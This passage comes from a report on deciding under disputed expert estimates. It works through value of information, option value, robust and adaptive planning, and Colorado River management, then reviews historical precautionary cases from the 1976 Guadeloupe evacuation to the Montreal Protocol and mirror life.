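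The approach also doesn't solve the problem of repeated caution. The government facing 100 threats would still buy every safeguard, as it would under full maxmin, and would save money only on smaller threats.

### Setting the dial to get the desired answer

A minister who has seen the five estimates can get either answer by choosing whether to require medium or high confidence. Measuring the stakes by the worst possible outcome doesn't prevent this, because almost any action could conceivably end in disaster.

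Less obvious choices can have the same effect. Suppose medium confidence requires four experts, and the organiser starts with C and adds the others in order of their distance from C. If distance is measured in percentage points, the closest three are B, A and D, so the range stops at 1% and the minister does not buy the safeguard in the small version. If distance is measured by ratios, E is closer than A, because E's 20% is 40 times C's estimate and A's is one-fiftieth of it. The range then reaches 20%, and the minister buys the safeguard.

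An insurer that doubles an average makes one arbitrary choice, which everybody can see. The confidence approach involves several such choices, so the decision-maker should fix and publish them before collecting any estimates. It would also help to test the same settings on past decisions. If those settings would have led the government to buy dozens of safeguards that it still thinks would have been a waste of money, it should either change the settings or explain why this threat is different.

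## Waiting, hedging and planning to change course

So far in this report, the decision-maker has had to choose once, using only today's evidence. In practice, they can often pay for a study first, or take a cheap precaution now and a larger one later if the danger seems to be growing.

### When to wait for evidence

With equal weights on the five experts, the best immediate choice in the safeguard example is to buy, at a cost of 20 units. Going without has an average expected loss of 43.2. Suppose a study could show which expert is right before the decision-maker chose. If it was A, B, C or D, they would go without and face an expected loss of 0.1, 1, 5 or 10. If it was E, they would buy for 20. The average expected cost would be

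(0.1 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 20)/5 = 7.2

The study therefore saves 12.8 units on average, so the decision-maker should pay no more than that for it. Economists call this saving the value of information.

Waiting for the study leaves people unprotected. Let f be the share of the hazard that falls before the results arrive. If A, B, C or D is right, the delay costs nothing, because the decision-maker would have gone without anyway. If E is right, it adds an expected loss of 200f. E has a fifth of the weight, so the delay adds 40f on average, and waiting pays only if

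7.2 + 40f < 20

This means f must be below about 32%. If the hazard is spread evenly over twenty years, the study has to finish within about six years.

Real studies are less conclusive. Suppose this one only indicates whether E or the other four are closer to the truth, and is right 80% of the time. It gives a reassuring result 68% of the time, and the decision-maker then goes without, with an expected loss of 15.6. The rest of the time, the decision-maker buys. The average cost is 17.0, so the study is worth only 3 units, and waiting is worthwhile only if f is below about 9%. A study that is right 70% of the time is worth nothing, because the expected loss from going without would be 23 even after a reassuring result, and the decision-maker would buy whatever the study found.

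An expert who is sure of their view sees no value in a study to find out who is right, so the decision-maker, who isn't sure, should decide whether to pay for one.

Temporary protection can be better than either buying or waiting. Suppose the decision-maker can rent the safeguard at a price proportional to the hazard it covers. If 32% of the hazard occurs during the study, renting for that time costs 32% of 20, or 6.4. The rest of the period then costs 68% of 7.2, or 4.9, for a total of 11.3 instead of 20.

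### Irreversible choices

Waiting is more valuable when one of the choices can't be undone. Suppose a town could earn 6 units this decade by building on a marsh. Next decade, the developed land will turn out to be either 10 units better than the marsh or 20 units worse, with equal probability. Building now gains an average of 6 + (10 − 20)/2, or 1 unit, more than never building. If the town will know by next decade which case it is in, it can wait and build only in the good case, which gains an average of 10/2, or 5 units.

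Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea behind this example in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry introduced it separately the same year. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the example, it is 5 units, because keeping the marsh is worth 5 if we learn more by waiting and nothing if we don't.

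Economists also use "option value" for a different quantity. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that quasi-option value is the value of learning if we preserve. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's measure is the net value of preserving when we can learn. Here it is 4 units, the 5 from waiting minus the 1 from building now. Adding the two measures together would count the same benefit twice.

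Option value doesn't always favour precaution. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, as when a fishing fleet buys boats that have no other use. In the safeguard example, neither the catastrophe nor the 20-unit cost can be undone, and the calculation with f weighs one against the other.

### Why research can widen the gap first

People who commission research usually hope that it will bring the experts together, but it can first drive them further apart. Return to the test whose warning is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Suppose all five experts accept that figure, and that repeated warnings are independent. Each warning multiplies every expert's odds by ten:

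| Warnings | A | B | C | D | E | Experts who would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 20% | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 71% | 3 |
| 2 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 33% | 50% | 96% | 4 |
| 3 | 9.1% | 50% | 83% | 91% | 99.6% | 5 |

The gap between D and E grows from 19 percentage points to 62 after the first warning, then shrinks to 46 and finally to 9. It grows at first, although neither has misread the evidence, because D started so close to zero that a tenfold increase in the odds adds only about 8 points.

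After the first warning, the experts who recommend buying also go from a minority to a majority. An organiser who judged the research by the size of the gap between the experts would call it a failure at that point, even though it had changed what most of the experts recommend.

The gap can also grow when experts interpret the same finding differently. After a near miss, D might conclude that the existing protections work, while E might conclude that the hazard is more active than anyone thought. If D halves the odds and E doubles them, D falls to 0.5% and E rises to 33%. More near misses would push them further apart, so the next study should examine whether the protections or luck prevented the accident.

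### Robust decision-making, step by step

A decision-maker who can't settle the disagreement can look for an option that does acceptably well whoever is right. This is the aim of robust decision-making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed for "deep uncertainty", where the parties don't know or can't agree on the right model or probabilities. Analysts using this method start with the possible actions and look for the conditions in which each one fails, whereas many analysts first agree on a forecast and then choose the best action for it.

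The first step in the safeguard example is to list the options. The decision-maker can go without the safeguard, buy it now, or pay 1 unit to monitor for the warning and buy only if it comes. Suppose that 90% of catastrophes give a warning in time and that there is a 9% chance of a false alarm.

The second step is to run each option under every expert's model, and the third is to find where it fails. We could count an option as failing under a model if its expected loss is more than 10 units above the best option's. The option of going without fails if E is right, and buying now fails if any other expert is right. Monitoring passes under all five models if warnings are reliable, but it fails if E is right and fewer than about 88% of catastrophes give a warning in time.

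The fourth step is to revise the options to remove such weaknesses. Suppose that a partial protection costs 4 units and halves the risk immediately. The decision-maker could combine it with monitoring and still buy the full safeguard after a warning. The last step is to compare what remains:

| Option | A | B | C | D | E | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go without | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 200 | E is right |
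| Buy now | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | A, B, C or D is right |
| Monitor, then buy after a warning | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 26.0 | E is right and under 88% of catastrophes give a warning |
| Partial protection and monitoring, then buy after a warning | 6.8 | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 20.0 | E is right and under 79% give a warning |

The combined plan costs about 4 units more than monitoring alone if A to D are right, but it relies less on the warning if E is right. The decision-maker has to judge how reliable the warnings are instead of how likely E is to be right, and the warnings' reliability is easier to investigate.

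The method compares each option with the best one available, as minimax regret does, but it accepts any option that falls short by no more than a cutoff. The cutoff of 10 units is arbitrary, and the result depends on it. Buying now would pass on every view if the cutoff were 20, but no option would pass on every view if it were 5. Decision-makers should try several cutoffs before they rely on the result.

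### A lake with an unknown threshold

*Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compares robust approaches with the usual alternatives in a simulation of a village beside a clear lake. Development benefits the villagers but adds phosphorus to the water. If the phosphorus exceeds some unknown concentration, the lake suddenly turns cloudy, and the villagers lose far more than they gain from polluting.

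*Lab 4* (2025), an exercise from the university course ENGS 199.20, sets out the model. The lake keeps 20% of its phosphorus each year and receives about 0.1 units from nature, plus whatever the village adds. If the village adds a constant amount L each year, the average concentration is therefore (0.1 + L)/0.8. Once the concentration passes a threshold, the lake also recycles 0.25 units a year. The best estimate of the threshold is about 0.8, but it could lie anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9.

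If the villagers fully trust the best estimate, their optimal plan is to start with pollution of 0.31 and raise it gradually towards a safety margin below the estimated threshold. Even the initial level leads to a concentration of about 0.51, which is safe if the threshold is 0.8 but not if it is 0.3. If it is 0.3, they couldn't repair the damage by stopping, because nature and recycling alone would hold the lake at (0.1 + 0.25)/0.8, or 0.44, and it would stay cloudy.

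Lempert and Collins tested choosing the plan with the highest expected value, following the precautionary principle, and three versions of robustness. The three versions were giving up some of the best possible performance to depend less on assumptions, getting acceptable results over a wide range of thresholds, and keeping options open. All three led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins conclude that robust approaches keep the intent of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its shortcomings. They think robust strategies may be better than optimal ones when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough options.

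The course exercise compares the optimal plan with a much more cautious one, whose settings the instructor estimated from a graph. The optimal plan does 293 units worse than the cautious one if the threshold is 0.3, and 8 units better if it is 0.9. If these were the only two possible thresholds, the villagers would need to be at least 97% sure of the higher one to justify following the optimal plan. The numbers are only illustrative, because the instructor couldn't fully reproduce the original results.

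A later study of a similar lake, *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, also found that the strategy with the highest expected utility did much worse under deep uncertainty. But these are simulations of an invented lake, and Lempert helped develop the method that did well. The condition about having enough options also matters, because there would be no robust compromise to find if the safeguard's buyer could only buy it or go without.

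### Planning for the Colorado River

The US government has used this approach for a much larger decision. The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland. The rules for its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, expire in 2026. Hydrologists expect the river to get drier, but the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dams, says there is no scientific consensus on how likely each possible future is.

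The agency therefore didn't assign probabilities in its draft plan. Its *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) describes 400 possible sequences of river flow from five collections. One repeats the record since 1988, two use climate models, one resamples a sixteenth-century drought, and one combines a drying trend with more variable flows. Analysts ran every proposed set of rules through all 400 sequences and recorded how often each set met its goals and what kind of flow made it fail. RiverWare (2026), a user-group page for the modelling software, reports that the final plan also used 400 sequences.

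The average flow in these sequences ranges from about 8 to 20 million acre-feet a year. (One acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot.) The historical average is 14.6 million, but flow has averaged 12.4 million since 2000, and over a quarter of the sequences are drier than that.

Success in 300 of the 400 sequences doesn't mean that a set of rules has a 75% chance of success. The analysts chose half of the sequences to be as different as possible from those they already had, after removing 996 very wet ones from one collection. That is sensible for a stress test, but a different selection could change the scores. Experts who disagree about probabilities can easily end up disagreeing about which futures to include.

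In its *Final Environmental Impact Statement* (July 2026), the Bureau of Reclamation warns that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts in water deliveries might not stabilise the reservoirs. After four years of talks, the seven states that share the Colorado River had not agreed on long-term rules. The agency proposed a ten-year framework under which it would normally issue new operating rules every two years, instead of fixing rules for about twenty years. Cuts to the lower states could reach 3.0 million acre-feet a year, compared with 0.6 million under the "no action" option.

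A conservation coalition, in comments published by Audubon (2026), supported the draft's method and agreed that temporary emergency measures weren't a long-term strategy. Colorado River District's *Comments regarding Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell* (2026) objected that the draft put predictability for lower-basin users ahead of how much water there would be. That dispute is partly about values, so running more sequences wouldn't settle it.

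### Agreeing on what would change the decision

An adaptive plan commits the decision-maker to particular changes if particular things happen. It needs four parts:

| Part | In the safeguard example |
|---|---|
| A cheap step now | Partial protection for 4 units and monitoring for 1 |
| A named indicator | The test, run regularly by a laboratory with no stake in the purchase |
| A threshold agreed in advance | One warning |
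| A prepared response | Buy the full safeguard at once, with money already set aside |

Experts who disagree about the catastrophe can agree on the indicator because of how Bayes' rule works:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a warning if the catastrophe is coming / chance of a warning if it isn't)

A and E disagree about the old odds but accept the same ratio of 10. The organiser should therefore ask each expert for the two chances in the bracket, which is a more specific way of looking for a crux. If B thinks warnings are equally common either way, B's ratio is 1 and no number of warnings will change B's mind, so the organiser should look for another indicator.

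One warning is a reasonable threshold here because C, D and E would all favour buying after it. A and B would still be opposed, but they may accept the plan as a compromise. A puts the chance of a warning at only 9%, and so expects the plan to cost 6.8 units, compared with 20 for buying now. Sceptics can easily promise to respond to a warning they don't expect. Negotiating that response is much harder after the warning has come and everyone knows who will pay.

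The plan also needs a way to end the partial protection. If several years of tests give no warning, the decision-maker should check whether a working test would have detected the danger by then. If so, they can consider dropping the protection.

### How adaptive plans fail

The plan is of little use if the catastrophe gives no warning. With equal weights, monitoring alone is cheaper than buying now only if more than about 60% of catastrophes give a warning in time. How early the warning must come depends on how long the response takes, so a warning two years ahead is too late if the safeguard takes three years to build.

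Sometimes people can get a warning only by approaching the danger. In the lake model, the villagers learn where the threshold is only when the phosphorus gets close to it. When the course exercise set the threshold at 0.3, the villagers following the optimal plan made sharp cuts only after the lake had turned cloudy. A plan that relies on such a warning needs a large safety margin from the start and an emergency response in case the warning never comes. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) lists crisis management alongside precaution and hedging as ways to deal with deep uncertainty.

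People may also move the threshold when they reach it. Western Livestock Journal's *Feds release draft Colorado River operations plan* (2026) reports that the river states missed a November 2025 deadline for a deal and got a new one, 14 February. They still had no long-term agreement in July. Missing a deadline for talks is less serious than ignoring a safety limit, but the temptation to move the threshold is the same, because enforcing either one hurts somebody immediately.

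Under the river framework, the agency must consult on further action if forecasts put Lake Powell below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000 feet. The framework doesn't specify that action, so the parties could have to negotiate during an emergency. The government can still act without their agreement, and a response fixed in advance might suit the conditions badly. As a compromise, the parties could agree on a default cut that takes effect unless they find a better one by a set date.

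A threshold may need revising if, for example, the test gives more false alarms than expected. To separate good reasons from excuses, the decision-maker could require new evidence about the indicator. The cost of the response shouldn't count as a reason, because everyone knew it when they agreed to the plan.

Cheap steps may be too small to matter. The Bureau of Reclamation admits that the rules it adopted for the Colorado River in 2007 were "not robust enough", and that the reservoirs stayed low despite almost continuous emergency measures. The cuts of 0.6 million acre-feet under the "no action" option also look small, because the river's average flow since 2000 is 2.2 million acre-feet below the long-term average. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* reports similar worries about some of the other options in the draft.

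A hedge that is too small can be worse than none. If the partial protection in the safeguard example removed only 5% of the risk instead of half, the combined plan's expected loss on E's view would rise from 20 to 29, compared with 26 for monitoring alone. Anyone who proposes a cheap first step should therefore estimate how much of the loss it would prevent if the most worried expert is right.

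## Decisions to take precautions on a disputed warning

In the 1970s and 1980s, officials and scientists acted on several disputed warnings. They evacuated part of a Caribbean island, vaccinated 42 million Americans against an influenza virus that never spread, paused a new kind of genetic research, and agreed to halve the use of chemicals that might be destroying the ozone layer. We can ask four questions about each decision. How far apart were the experts? Did the dissent reach the person who had to decide? Which rule did that person in effect use? And could they change it later?

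The outcome is a poor test of whether such a decision was right. If the true probability in the safeguard example is 20%, there is an 80% chance that the catastrophe would not have happened even without the safeguard. In that case the purchase would look like a waste of money, even though it was the right choice given what anyone knew at the time.

### Guadeloupe, 1976

La Soufrière, a volcano on the French island of Guadeloupe, exploded without immediate warning on 8 July 1976, after a year of increasingly frequent earthquakes beneath it. About 25,000 people fled without waiting for an order. It was a steam explosion, a type that throws out old rock and is dangerous mainly near the summit. Scientists disagreed about whether magma was also rising. If it was, Guadeloupe might suffer something like the 1902 eruption of Mount Pelée on Martinique, which killed nearly 28,000 people.

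The best-known sceptic was Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of the Paris Institute of Earth Physics. *Rapport de la mission volcanologique au volcan de la Soufrière* (Tazieff, 1976) describes the team of six he took to the island that July at the government's request. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) gives a timeline of who said what. Tazieff thought no magma was involved, and that warning signs would come before any large eruption. Before leaving for Ecuador, he called the chance of a deadly cloud of hot gas and ash extremely low.

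On 10 August a visiting expert, Tomblin, estimated a 25% chance that magma was present and a 50% chance of a large eruption if it was, or 12.5% overall. Two or three days later, analysts reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which seemed to prove that new magma was near the surface. By 15 August Tomblin, the head of the local observatory and the head of the government's scientific committee all called the process irreversible. The Préfet, the French state's chief official on the island, completed an evacuation of about 73,600 people that day. According to Hincks and colleagues, nobody was injured, and about 2,000 people refused to leave. The next day the Préfet put the chance that nothing would happen at one in 10,000.

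That was far more certainty than Tomblin's figures had supported six days earlier. Komorowski, Morin and colleagues (2017), in *Challenges of Volcanic Crises on Small Islands States*, write that the authorities wanted one clear answer from scientists, not a range of more and less likely outcomes. In response, the scientists argued for opposite conclusions in the press and on television, each side claiming certainty. The Préfet therefore heard the dissent, but as a public quarrel that gave him no way to compare the two sides' reasons.

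He followed a rule close to maximin. The French president had asked for a zero-risk policy in May, and the authorities tried to eliminate any risk of deaths from the volcano without fully weighing the harm from the evacuation. The evacuation cost about $342 million, not counting uninsured belongings and livestock.

Even so, a rule that weighed the costs could have led to the same order. Suppose the evacuation would have saved 28,000 lives in an eruption like Mount Pelée's. If the chance of such an eruption was 12.5%, as Tomblin estimated, the evacuation saved 3,500 lives on average, at a cost of about $98,000 each. If the chance was 1%, it saved 280 on average, at about $1.2 million each. This calculation assumes that people couldn't have left later, after a clearer warning. Tazieff thought they could, but many of the scientists believed that the worst explosion was most likely to come at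 the start of an eruption, as in 1902, and the explosion of 8 July had given no immediate notice. The scientists would therefore have done better to argue about whether a big eruption would give enough warning than about whether one was coming.

The Préfet could reverse the decision, and he did so in stages. From 6 September people could return to most areas by day to work, and on 15 September he declared some places safe at night too. Four days later the Los Alamos laboratory reported that ash from the July explosion contained no fresh glass, which meant that the report that had helped trigger the evacuation was wrong. In November an international committee endorsed the August decision, judged the direct risk to be low and recommended that people go home, although Beauducel (2008) points out that strong eruptive events were still in progress at the time. The evacuation did not formally end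 until 15 December.

The August evacuation order was reasonable, but the slow return is harder to defend. Nobody had said in advance what evidence would be enough to let people go home, and the Préfet did not ask for an international group of experts to review the situation until October.

No magmatic eruption occurred, although the worried scientists may well have been right about the magma. Feuillard, Allègre and colleagues, several of whom had taken part in the dispute, called the crisis "a still-born magmatic eruption" in *The 1975–1977 crisis of la Soufrière de Guadeloupe (F.W.I.)* (1983). Later studies of chlorine in the island's hot springs also point to magma that rose and then stalled.

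In 2007 seven volcanologists spent two days estimating how strongly each kind of observation from 1976 should count as evidence. Their combined answers gave a probability of about 40% for a magmatic eruption as of 31 August 1976, and 50% for no eruption. Komorowski, Hincks and colleagues conclude in *Improving crisis decision-making at times of uncertain volcanic unrest (Guadeloupe, 1976)* (2015) that a formal analysis like this would have supported the evacuation. It would also have shown that nobody had good grounds for certainty. The volcanologists used only observations available in 1976, but they admitted they couldn't fully forget what they had learned since.

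### Montserrat

The Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, near Guadeloupe, began erupting in 1995. In 1996 the Los Angeles Times' *Volcanoes* suggested that Montserrat might repeat Guadeloupe's experience of a long evacuation and no big eruption. The following year, eruptions destroyed the evacuated capital, Plymouth.

Scientists on Montserrat had learned from the quarrel of 1976. *Le politiste face aux volcans* (Devès, Ribémont and Komorowski, 2021) compares the two crises, using archives from the first. On Montserrat, the experts used structured elicitation to put numbers on their uncertainty. Devès and colleagues think this helped specialists with very different working habits produce a joint assessment that still took account of divergent opinions. The forecasts covered six months, which gave the authorities time to plan without requiring the scientists to forecast too far ahead.

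However good the probabilities elicited from volcanologists are, an evacuation plan still has to give people a way to support themselves while they are away. On 25 June 1997, the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat killed 19 people inside the zone that officials had closed. Some of them had gone back to tend their crops.

### The United States swine flu programme, 1976

In February 1976, doctors found a swine influenza virus among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One recruit had died. The virus resembled the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic. In March, the head of the Center for Disease Control recommended making enough vaccine for the whole country and giving it before the next winter, and President Gerald Ford agreed.

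Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, examined the decision afterwards for the new health secretary, Joseph Califano. The advisers' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ran from about 2% to 20%, but Ford never saw this range. Neustadt and Fineberg explain that doctors, especially older ones, rarely thought in probabilities and disliked being asked for them. Some scientists estimated the odds, but only as a favour to a colleague who was writing a paper. When Ford gathered leading scientists at the White House and invited objections, nobody raised any.

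A tenfold disagreement about the chance of a pandemic probably didn't matter for the decision to make the vaccine. Congress provided $135 million for the programme. The 1957 influenza pandemic had killed roughly 70,000 Americans. If a new pandemic would be as deadly and the vaccine would prevent half the deaths, then even with a 2% chance of a pandemic, the programme would save 700 lives on average, at about $193,000 each.

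Vaccinating everybody was a separate decision, and it could have waited. Russell Alexander, a member of the centre's advisory committee, favoured stockpiling the vaccine until the virus reappeared. He also asked what evidence would persuade the committee to switch to a stockpile, and got no clear answer. Officials replied that influenza could spread faster than anyone could distribute the doses. Their concern was reasonable, because the programme went on to vaccinate 42 million people in about ten weeks, and at that rate it would have needed most of a year to reach 200 million. But officials could have vaccinated the people at highest risk first and kept the rest of the vaccine ready.

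Ford's advisers followed the rule of preparing for the worst and in effect gave him one option, to make the vaccine and use it. Neustadt and Fineberg criticise officials for deciding more than they had to in March and for not preparing to reconsider. The virus did not reappear that summer, yet vaccination went ahead in October.

Officials stopped the vaccination programme in mid-December, after doctors had reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often causes paralysis and sometimes kills. Later studies put the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases in all. Nobody could have predicted that figure in March, but officials could have foreseen that a programme meant for 200 million people might reveal a rare side effect. Stockpiling the vaccine instead of giving it immediately would have avoided that harm unless the virus came back.

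The halt had its own downside, as officials also withheld stocks of influenza vaccine. Califano recalls in Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* that whether to release them was one of his first difficult decisions in office.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–76

The researchers themselves called for the pause in genetic research. The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* describes one of their fears, that E. coli bacteria carrying genes from a disease-causing organism might spread cancer. According to *Asilomar Conference*, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg in April 1974 recommended that scientists temporarily stop the most dangerous experiments, that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set up an advisory committee to draft guidelines, and that researchers meet to discuss the hazards.

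Nobody could say how much the experts disagreed, because they had no accidents to count and few would put a number on the risk. When they met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, wanted the pause on recombinant DNA experiments to end without new restrictions. Others wanted to keep some experiments on hold. The organisers put their draft to a vote, and nearly everyone accepted that each experiment needed containment.

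The conference matched the precautions to each experiment, so it did not have to settle who was right about the danger. It used four levels of containment, from minimal to high. Experiments with well-understood organisms needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice, while a few other experiments were too dangerous to do at all. Researchers also had to use bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. Berg wrote in *Summary Statement* that scientists would need to re-examine from time to time whether the containment matched the hazards.

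The NIH issued strict guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976. In the late 1970s, government researchers tested the original fear directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into E. coli and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself, which supported the sceptics. The NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s.

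The procedure's weakness was that most of the voters wanted to do the research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary ban on the riskier experiments planned at Harvard and MIT. A panel of residents heard both sides and let the work go ahead with some extra safeguards. The panel's decision was close to the scientists', but residents had been able to ask their own questions first.

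### The Montreal Protocol, 1987

The International Risk Governance Council, in the account given earlier, dates the proof that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer to 1985. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica that year, but they hadn't yet proved its cause. Talbot, in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*, writes that the link between CFCs and the hole was still uncertain when governments signed the treaty in September 1987, and that data released afterwards confirmed it. Some scientists had suggested that natural changes in air circulation might explain the hole. The US National Academy of Sciences had also lowered its estimate of long-term global ozone loss, from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. DeSombre notes that both the harm and the cost of acting were uncertain when negotiations began.

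This dissent reached the negotiators, some of whom represented countries with large chemical industries, and they compromised on a partial cut. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, countries agreed to reduce five major ozone-depleting substances to half their 1986 levels by 1999. This fell between a complete phase-out, which a government sure of the danger would have wanted, and no cut at all, which one sure there was no danger would have wanted.

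A permanent 50% cut in CFCs would have been too small if the worried scientists were right, because CFCs last for decades and would have kept building up. The Montreal Protocol therefore required governments to review the evidence in 1990 and at least every four years after that. They had to appoint panels of experts at least a year before each review, so they couldn't wait until the talks began to assess the science.

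Governments could also act quickly on what the panels found. A two-thirds majority could tighten the limits on a chemical already covered by the treaty, and the change then bound every member without further ratification. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces the first such decision, which governments adopted in London on 29 June 1990, citing the expert assessments. It took effect the following March. They agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000, and later moved the deadline to 1996 for richer countries. Adding new chemicals still required a slower amendment, but by 2008 the treaty covered 96 chemicals.

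In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, presented the treaty to the Senate as an example of science serving public policy. He was a participant, but the dates support his view. Governments made a moderate cut while the cause was in dispute and a complete one after the evidence had come in. Manufacturers could develop substitutes in the meantime, which helped. The same schedule would have been much less useful if the first cut had required an industry to close.

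### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things have a "handedness", or chirality, like a left or right glove. Proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA is right-handed. Mirror life would reverse all of them. Nobody has made a mirror organism, and in December 2024, 38 experts warned in the journal *Science* against making one. Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts* summarises their case. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without much resistance. Many natural predators of bacteria probably couldn't attack it either.

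Some of the people who gave the warning had been trying to build a mirror cell. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass explain that they began working on one around 2018 and now think this research should stop unless compelling evidence shows the risks to be acceptable. People rarely oppose funding for their own research, so this is some evidence that they are sincere, though it doesn't prove they are right.

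The objections concern whether a mirror bacterium could be made and how dangerous it would be. Ting Zhu, a biochemist who builds mirror-image molecules, supported caution but doubted that anyone could make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. (The 38 experts thought it was at least a decade away.) A critic named Perrin thought the warning had said too little about how the immune system might respond, what a bacterium needs to cause disease, and which existing drugs might work, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). British government advisers have said that reversed molecules could help a bacterium evade the immune system but could also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

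The experts assessed the risk in words, so we can't calculate how far apart the two sides are. This may not matter much for the decision about a whole organism. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that by most accounts mirror bacteria lack substantial benefits, and chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them. If we lose very little by giving up the organism, the break-even probability of catastrophe is tiny, and even a sceptic like Perrin could accept a ban. A ban can also be lifted later, but the spread of a bacterium through soil and oceans probably can't be reversed.

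Deciding where to stop is harder. Mirror molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but better tools for making them could also bring a mirror cell closer. A mirror ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, would help with making the drugs and also bring a mirror cell closer. Issues in Science and Technology's *How to Safely Study “Mirror Life”* (2025) reports a proposal by John H. Evans and four colleagues to review exploratory research at a series of decision points instead of banning it. This resembles Asilomar's graded approach. It would work only if the reviewers could identify the last safe step, which might depend on progress in other fields, such as building ordinary cells from scratch.

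So far the response to warnings about mirror life has consisted mostly of statements and guidance. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that scientists at a 2025 conference commemorating the Asilomar meeting signed an appeal against creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it wouldn't pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The main British research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse, and one biosecurity expert was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed.

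According to BBC Science Focus, the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing, because laboratories had built several of the basic parts. According to kz24.news, the RAND Corporation proposed a strategy in July to prevent anyone in the world from creating it, and an international conference discussed the subject in Singapore on 28 September. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* argues for global rules and for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, while allowing useful mirror molecules.

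Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* says that the voluntary halt has held because researchers agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous work, the field was small, no state was racing to be first, and the pioneers were willing to stop. AI developers, it says, have not shown similar restraint. Its claim that the halt needed all five conditions is a guess from one case. Still, several of them could change within a decade, and the halt currently depends on every capable group choosing to respect it. Governments would find it easier to agree on screening and funding rules now, while hardly anyone has a stake in breaking them.

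### What the precautions cost

| Precaution | Cost | Who paid most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Guadeloupe evacuation | About $342 million, or $4,600 per evacuee | Evacuees and the island's economy |
| Swine flu vaccination | $135 million, or about $3 per person vaccinated, and roughly 400 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome | Taxpayers and the people who fell ill |
| Recombinant DNA pause | About seven months' delay to some experiments, then several years of strict rules | Research laboratories |
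| Montreal Protocol's first cut | Unknown at signing, and spread over more than a decade | Makers and users of the chemicals |
| Avoiding mirror life | Abandoned research projects | A few research groups |

These sacrifices aren't directly comparable, but people gave up much less when the precaution was against something new than when it disrupted their lives. The geneticists gave up experiments they had not yet done, while the people of southern Guadeloupe had to leave their homes, jobs and animals. This is a reason to investigate a warning about a new technology early, before many people depend on it.

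Every extra week of evacuation in Guadeloupe added to the cost, so better evidence in September was very valuable. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, delay made the later cuts cheaper because companies were developing substitutes, although it also let more CFCs into the air.

The table does not include the loss of trust. Komorowski, Morin and colleagues report that some people in Guadeloupe still think the evacuation was unnecessary, and that many suspect it was politically motivated. Before the eruption, the government had begun moving the banana port from Basse-Terre, the island's administrative capital, to Pointe-à-Pitre, the commercial centre. The evacuation reinforced the move and helped to ruin Basse-Terre's economy. The volcano has shown renewed unrest since 1992, so officials may one day have to ask residents of the same towns to leave on another uncertain warning.

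## Decisions to go ahead despite a disputed warning

Other decision-makers went ahead despite disputed warnings. American physicists exploded the first atomic bomb, the British government reassured the public that beef was safe, and physicists near Geneva started the most powerful particle collider ever built. We can ask the same four questions about their decisions.

### The Trinity test, 1945

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project Astrophysics*). The bomb's heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and the energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to keep the reaction going until the whole atmosphere had burned.

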